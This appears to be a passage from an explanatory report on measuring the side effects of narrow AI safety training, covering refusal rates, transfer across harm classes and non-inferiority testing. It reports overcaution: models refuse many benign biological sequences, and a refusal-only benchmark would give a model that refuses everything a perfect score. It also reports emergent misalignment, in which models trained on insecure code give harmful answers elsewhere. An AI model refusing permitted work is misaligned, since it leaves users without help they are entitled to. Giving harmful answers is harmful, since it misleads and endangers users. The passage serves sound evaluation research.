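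*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that first screens exchanges with a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity. The paper reports the refusal rate over the first week of live traffic and describes it as acceptable. A week of traffic can give a far more precise estimate than 5,000 conversations, but it doesn't reduce dilution. It should, however, contain enough conversations about chemistry and biology to calculate a separate refusal rate for each.

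*BioFirewall* (2026) provides some direct evidence for biology. It compared how often three Claude models refused to screen toxin sequences with how often they refused to screen benign biological sequences.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused (95% interval) | Benign sequences refused (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% (63.7% to 84.6%) | 6.6% (4.2% to 9.4%) |
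| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% (73.8% to 88.3%) | 37.6% (32.7% to 42.6%) |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, the only models that refused anything, refused toxins at similar rates, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many benign sequences. A model can therefore refuse most toxins without a high rate of over-refusal. The comparison cannot show which safeguard caused the refusals, because the models differ in many ways and neither was tested before and after a change.

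How an analyst counts refusals can also hide the problem. If a model declines to assess a sequence, the analyst can exclude that sequence or count the refusal as a hazard warning. In *BioFirewall*, this choice changed the measured toxin detection rate about tenfold. Excluding refusals would also remove Sonnet 5's refusals of benign sequences from its error rate.

A model can become less helpful without refusing, for example by giving vague answers. The DiagSafe benchmark of Li, Huang and colleagues scores usefulness separately from safety, from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets 1, while a 3 requires a direct and factually consistent answer. DiagSafe applies this score to harmful prompts, but a similar score on legitimate chemistry questions could detect a decline that a count of refusals would miss.

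### Training on one harm class and testing on another

Narrow safety training can also improve safety in classes it did not target. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many harm classes for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal activities for others.

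To keep some categories out of the narrow training data, the researchers removed harassment prompts that also concerned chemical or biological weapons, and checked that the prompts about illegal activities did not concern misinformation. They then tested every model five times on each of 240 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the unsafe rates for models trained on responses written to follow rules based on virtue ethics.

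| Harm class (number of prompts) | Before training | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal activities | Trained on many classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (21) | 85.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| General harmful content (18) | 95.6% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Misinformation (54) | 90.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Illegal activities (53) | 93.2% | 17.4% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
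| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| All classes (240) | 92.1% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 4.4% |

Harassment makes up 21 of the 240 prompts. If training on harassment had changed only that class, the overall unsafe rate would have fallen by about 7 points. It fell by 70, so roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from outside the target. Dividing the overall change by harassment's share of the prompts would give a fall of about 800 points in that class, which is impossible.

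However, transfer was far from complete. The model trained on harassment had an unsafe rate of 1% in its target class but gave unsafe responses to 44% of the chemical and biological prompts. A developer could not have seen this from the target score or the overall rate of 22%. The model trained on illegal activities did much better on those prompts, but this is a weaker test of transfer. The researchers screened its training data for misinformation, not for chemical and biological requests, and their chemical and biological test prompts include a question about where to buy party drugs.

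The other three sets of rules, based on different views of ethics, gave a similar pattern. After training on harassment, the unsafe rate for chemical and biological requests was between 32% and 44%. After training on illegal activities, the rate for misinformation was between 15% and 29%. No harm class got worse in any of the eight narrowly trained models, but the original model already gave unsafe responses to at least 85% of the prompts in every class, which left little room for that. A developer updating a model that already refuses most harmful requests has less to gain from transfer and more to lose. A version of HarmBench with only harmful requests also can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

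Del Pinal and colleagues also conclude that the best set of rules depends on how narrow the training is, but the evidence for these rankings is much weaker than the evidence for transfer. Among models trained on harassment, for example, the one with consequentialist rules had an overall unsafe rate of 18.5%, compared with 22.0% for virtue ethics. That difference is about two standard errors if all 1,200 responses from each model are independent, as the significance test assumed, but closer to one if the five responses to each prompt usually agree.

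*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that uses a deliberately unsafe model to help identify harmful parts of a fine-tuning dataset. That model's training included no examples about privacy, yet the method still preserved safety much better than standard fine-tuning when researchers added harmful privacy examples to the dataset. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues report that in their preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a model to resist successful attacks did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code.

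Removing a model's knowledge of one hazard seems to have less effect on its knowledge of others. In the WMDP experiments, which did not target chemistry, Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous chemistry fell from 44.2% to 40.5%. The test has about 400 questions, so this drop is only about one standard error.

### Why the effects can spread

If a model uses the same internal mechanism to recognise and refuse every kind of harmful request, training it to refuse requests for harassment should also make it more likely to refuse requests about weapons, as well as harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If each kind had its own mechanism, training on one would leave the others mostly unchanged.

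*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models do share a mechanism across types of harm, but one for producing harmful responses rather than refusing them. To test this, the researchers used examples from one category to choose which of the model's parameters to remove, then tested the model on another category, excluding examples that belonged to both. They also separately measured a model's ability to produce harmful content, refuse a request, recognise the request as harmful and explain why. An intervention could change one of these abilities and leave another intact, which matters if a company also uses the model to moderate content.

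Another explanation is that narrow training changes the character a model adopts. According to the *persona selection* hypothesis, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes one of them dominant. A few hundred examples of refusing harassment might therefore bring out a generally conscientious character.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested this by asking their models whether they agreed with moral statements. The original model agreed with 63% of the positions associated with duty-based ethics. A model trained on harassment requests with rules from duty-based ethics agreed with 96%, and one trained on the same requests with consequentialist rules agreed with 32%. The models learned more than whether to refuse harassment, and a safety score could not have shown the difference. But the training responses sometimes included moral reasoning,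 so the models may have learned to repeat certain arguments without acquiring a consistent character.

*Emergent misalignment* is a harmful version of this kind of spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code, without telling the user that it was insecure, also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. An evaluator who checked only other programming tasks would have missed this change. The finding shows that side effects can appear far from the target of training, but it is not evidence that narrow safety training does similar damage, because these models were trained on harmful behavior.

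For this reason, an evaluator should still run broad tests as well as tests of the nearest categories. An average over many subjects or harm classes works well for detecting a change that affects most of them, such as the 70-point fall in the harassment experiment.

### Testing for "no harm elsewhere"

A non-significant difference in a nearby category is weak evidence that narrow safety training did no damage there. For example, if Zephyr-7B's college biology score is based on 144 questions, its fall from 65.3% to 64.6% amounts to one answer. That is encouraging, but treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval from a gain of about 10 points to a loss of about 12, which doesn't rule out serious damage.

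A *non-inferiority test* checks whether any loss in nearby categories is small enough to tolerate. Before training, the evaluator sets the largest tolerable loss for each category. After training, the evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss, and the model passes only if the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of 5 points, an interval from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 4 passes. An interval from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12 fails, even though the difference is not statistically significant. An interval from a loss of 1 point to a loss of 3 passes because the loss, though statistically significant, is within the limit.

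If the training has no true effect on a category whose rate is p, and M is the largest tolerable loss, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/M²

prompts in each test, assuming different prompts before and after. The table gives some examples.

| Nearby category | Rate before training | Largest tolerable loss | Prompts needed in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a neighbouring subject | 50% | 5 points | 1,570 |
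| Refusals of legitimate chemistry questions | 2% | 1 point | 3,080 |
| Unsafe responses in another harm class | 20% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| Unsafe responses in a very grave harm class | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 3,120 |

MMLU's 166 virology questions are far too few for the first of these tests. The interval would extend to a loss of about 11 points even if the score did not change. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts would be too few for the second test, even if they were all about chemistry.

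Testing on the same prompts before and after training can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose 5 answers in the college biology example changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The paired interval would run from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of just under 5, so the model would pass if the limit were a 5-point loss. If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right, the interval would extend to a loss of about 9 points and the model would fail. Developers should therefore publish how many answers changed in each direction, along with the two scores.

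If a model has to pass in every nearby category, the evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because a lucky pass in one category can't make up for a failure in another. But a harmless intervention becomes more likely to fail somewhere by chance. With five independent categories and an 80% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is 33%. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 70% more prompts in every category.

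The limits should also apply to the total change since a fixed earlier version of the model. If each of five updates lowers virology accuracy by 3 points and the evaluator compares each model only with the one before it, every update could pass a 5-point limit even though the model loses 15 points overall.
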